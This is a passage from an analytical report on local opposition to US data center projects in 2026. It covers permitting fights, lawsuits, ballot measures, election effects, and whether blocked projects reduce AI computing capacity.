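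In early 2026 Natelli withdrew its applications for annexation and rezoning. It blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction, Rogelberg reported. Opponents can reasonably claim some credit if their protests led officials to change the ordinance. But developers also cancel projects because they can't get power or a tenant, and a company that has run out of money may prefer to blame local rules.

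### How opposition changed Project Jupiter

A project with approval and plenty of money is much harder to stop. Commissioners in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, backed Project Jupiter in September 2025 despite protests. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces what happened next through state and federal filings.

The campus was going to generate its own electricity with two separate groups of gas turbines. In its applications, the company promised that each group would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold at which stricter rules for major polluters apply. State regulators found that one group could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the company's plan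 to amend its applications.

Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells instead. It expected the fuel cells to emit about 37 tons a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 500 tons in the original applications. The data center is still coming, but people nearby will have cleaner air than under the first plan.

The fuel cells also need gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't approved the route, and environmental groups asked to take part in the case. In May the commission began a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect the campus to have power until 2029.

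Opponents probably caused only part of that delay. The developer relied on pollution limits that regulators didn't think it could meet and on a pipeline without an approved route. Either problem could have held up the project without any protest. Still, thousands of comments made it harder for regulators to approve the plan quietly. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that by September Oracle was taking steps to protect itself from the cost of the delays.

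### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

Developers who expect to lose increasingly withdraw before the vote, so that opponents in other counties can't cite a public rejection. They then look for a friendlier town, submit a different design, or choose land outside city limits, where fewer officials have to approve the project. Large companies keep land in several places so they can switch. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe these practices as common but don't say how many projects have moved, and there seems to be no published count.

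Developers sometimes pursue a rejected project on the same site. After Tucson's council unanimously rejected a data center planned for the Sonoran Desert, the developer, Beale Infrastructure, continued to pursue it under county rules. Because the city hadn't annexed the land, Beale couldn't rely on city water and switched to an air-cooled design. This was an important gain for opponents worried about water, but not for those who wanted to keep the desert undeveloped.

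When a developer is negotiating with several towns for one campus, a refusal by one town may only move the project to one of the others. A tracker would still count the project as blocked and add its full value to the total.

Moving a project gets harder as more places refuse data centers. Developers passed over some sites because of problems such as weak transmission lines, and a second-choice site may take longer to connect or cost more to run. Governments have also begun to act before anyone proposes a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). A developer leaving one county may find that neighboring counties have already adopted moratoriums.

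### When a developer sues the town

Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, expects more of these disputes to end up in court. Opponents have sued too, but a developer's lawsuit can be particularly effective against a small town, which may not be able to afford a long case.

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 2,300 residents, refused to rezone farmland for the data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle now plan to use. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, claiming exclusionary zoning. Michigan law generally bars a local government from completely prohibiting a type of land use if the area has a demonstrated need for it and a suitable site. The developer argued that the township had left no place for a data center.

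The township could have answered that a data center needn't be in Saline Township, since electricity customers and internet users can be served from elsewhere. It could also have defended the vote as an objection to this particular site. The board settled within weeks, so no judge ruled on either argument. A court order known as a consent judgment let the project go ahead without a second rezoning vote for residents to attend, in return for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

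The case shows why an outright ban can be riskier than it looks. Pennsylvania courts also expect local governments to make room for every lawful use of land, so a town in either state may be safer allowing data centers in one industrial zone, with strict limits on noise and water use, than banning them everywhere. In most states, judges give elected officials broad freedom to refuse a rezoning, and a developer would usually have to prove that the decision was arbitrary or that officials broke their own procedures.

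### What voters have changed

Voters often act too late to stop the project that angered them. When Port Washington's voters demanded a say over tax incentives in April 2026, the city had already approved its deal for the Vantage campus. The same month, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members about a week after the council approved a $6 billion data center. The new members couldn't easily undo the approval, because courts often protect a developer who has already spent money relying on one.

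The results in Festus may matter more to council members elsewhere. Fear of losing office was enough to end the project in Matthews, North Carolina. That would not appear in any election tracker as a win for opponents, because nobody there had to vote.

Monterey Park voters took a more direct step in June by banning data centers. A council can usually end its own moratorium with a vote, but undoing a ban that voters passed normally takes another election.

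Of the 41 local measures on November 3, 21 were in Ohio and seven in Illinois, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The Ohio communities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five others in the state approved complete bans. One Wisconsin community required voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, including data centers.

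Some of the 41 measures asked voters to allow or endorse data centers, although Political Wire quoted CNBC as saying that all of them would restrict construction. Voters in Nevada rejected a proposal to permit data centers in one area, and voters in a New Jersey community voted against an advisory question supporting them. Several of the Illinois questions were also advisory, so officials can legally ignore the results. The industry's one win, in Harwood, North Dakota, was indirect, because voters there rejected an extra review for industrial projects of all kinds, including data centers.

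A different tracker showed 33 restrictions passing or leading late on election night, with about a dozen results still to come, according to News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). The results were so one-sided that the exact number matters little. But they don't show how the rest of the country would vote, because opponents often choose where to hold these votes and have little reason to gather signatures in a town that wants a data center.

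Developers can also avoid the bans more easily than the vote results suggest, because the nine Ohio communities with new bans are small and a city's ban doesn't normally apply to land outside its limits. Experts quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Voters’ data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say*, thought the votes could lead to new state rules and encourage local officials to ask developers for more money for infrastructure and utilities. Those changes would affect many more projects than the bans.

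### Data centers in the midterms

Candidates who criticized data centers did well in November. Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers," and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas. In *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem is only getting bigger*, Herrera (2026) expected the Democrats' victories to upend politics in Washington and in the states where developers are building the most.

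Neither win proves that data centers decided the election. Democrats did well across the country, even where few people were talking about data centers, and Abbott had turned against unregulated construction months before he lost. Voters who disliked data centers could have chosen a candidate for other reasons. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centers had mixed effects on voting in rural counties, according to a summary on Planetizen, which also published McLaren's article.

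New governors can still change what gets built. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) used a database of projects to count those in states with new governors. The 41% is the maximum share these governors could affect, if all of them imposed a pause. Thomas expected pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules in many states, but not the end of the boom.

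### How much computing capacity is at stake

In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be late, and that up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction. It blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Many news stories used Sightline's estimates to claim that half of the year's data centers had been delayed or canceled, and some outlets reported possible delays as cancellations.

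SemiAnalysis, which uses satellite images and local filings, found much less disruption. Over the six months to June, its forecast for the data centers that the largest technology companies were building for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for those built by landlords changed by less than 5%. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that most canceled projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid, so they were never going to open in 2026.

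Local governments have adopted more than 300 moratoriums, including 173 in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. SemiAnalysis checked the projects in those areas, about 21 GW in total, and found that the moratoriums were likely to delay only three, totaling 2.3 GW. The others already had their permits, were outside the area covered, or wouldn't need approval until after the moratorium ended. Four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide pause, developers had plans for less than 5 MW.

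The 2.3 GW figure excludes a pause on permits by Texas's environmental regulator and data centers that developers never proposed because a county had made clear it would refuse them. A project stopped before it orders equipment might have opened in 2029, so its loss wouldn't show up in a forecast for 2026 or 2027. SemiAnalysis is probably right about the next year or so, but its method would miss much of what opponents are achieving over a longer period.

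Much construction was already under way by the autumn. Davis and Olson mapped 181 sites under construction and 539 planned. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that in the 20 states with the most new capacity, builders had started about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027. That is about 25 GW, more than five times the capacity that Heatmap found was canceled because of opposition in 2025.

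The comparison in dollars looks worse for the industry, partly because the two totals cover different lengths of time. Five large companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026, including the chips and other hardware inside them, or about $175 billion a quarter. Data Center Watch's first-quarter total of $130 billion is nearly three-quarters of that, but it counts what developers hoped to spend over several years, in many cases without having raised the money.

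SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, expects more than 50 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2027. Davis and Olson present that figure as if it were for the United States alone. Others expect less construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 GW, and dismisses his estimate as a hunch. It counts more than 24 GW at an advanced stage on just 40 campuses. If that count is right, Gerstner's number is almost certainly too low.

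The forecast for 2028 is much less certain. SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 GW of new US capacity that year, and builders haven't started most of it. Thirteen states account for 43.5 GW of the total, and ten of them elected a governor in November. Barkin and colleagues consider a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk. A data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a project due in mid-2028 would need to start by mid-2027, soon after the new governors take office.

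### Whether opposition slows AI

Stopping a data center slows AI only if the chips meant for it can't be used elsewhere. If companies can buy enough chips to fill 40 GW of new data centers and are building 45 GW, opponents could stop 5 GW of construction without reducing the amount of computing. If the companies are building only 35 GW, every gigawatt that opponents stop leaves more chips unused.

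Only 1.4% of data center space in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. This shortage suggests that delays to real projects, such as Project Jupiter, deprive AI companies of some computing power. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move from buildings to chips. If it does, blocking a data center will reduce total computing power by less, at least until chip production catches up.

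Opponents have a clearer effect on what companies pay. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. The developer in Saline Township agreed to pay $14 million. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a large campus, so a developer would pay them to avoid a year's delay. Towns could probably ask for much more before a company gave up on a site.

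When a county stops approving new data centers, it also helps the owners of existing ones, who face less competition and can charge higher rents. Large companies with land in several states can wait out a moratorium more easily than a small developer with one site. Protests against the power of big technology companies may therefore leave those companies with a larger share of the market, even if every company builds a little less.

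So far, local opposition has mostly affected where companies build, how they cool and power their data centers, and what they pay the neighbors. It would noticeably slow AI only if several of the largest states paused construction for a long time at once, while data center buildings were still scarcer than chips. Even then, companies could build more abroad, though moving tens of gigawatts of capacity would take years and the new sites would need power too.
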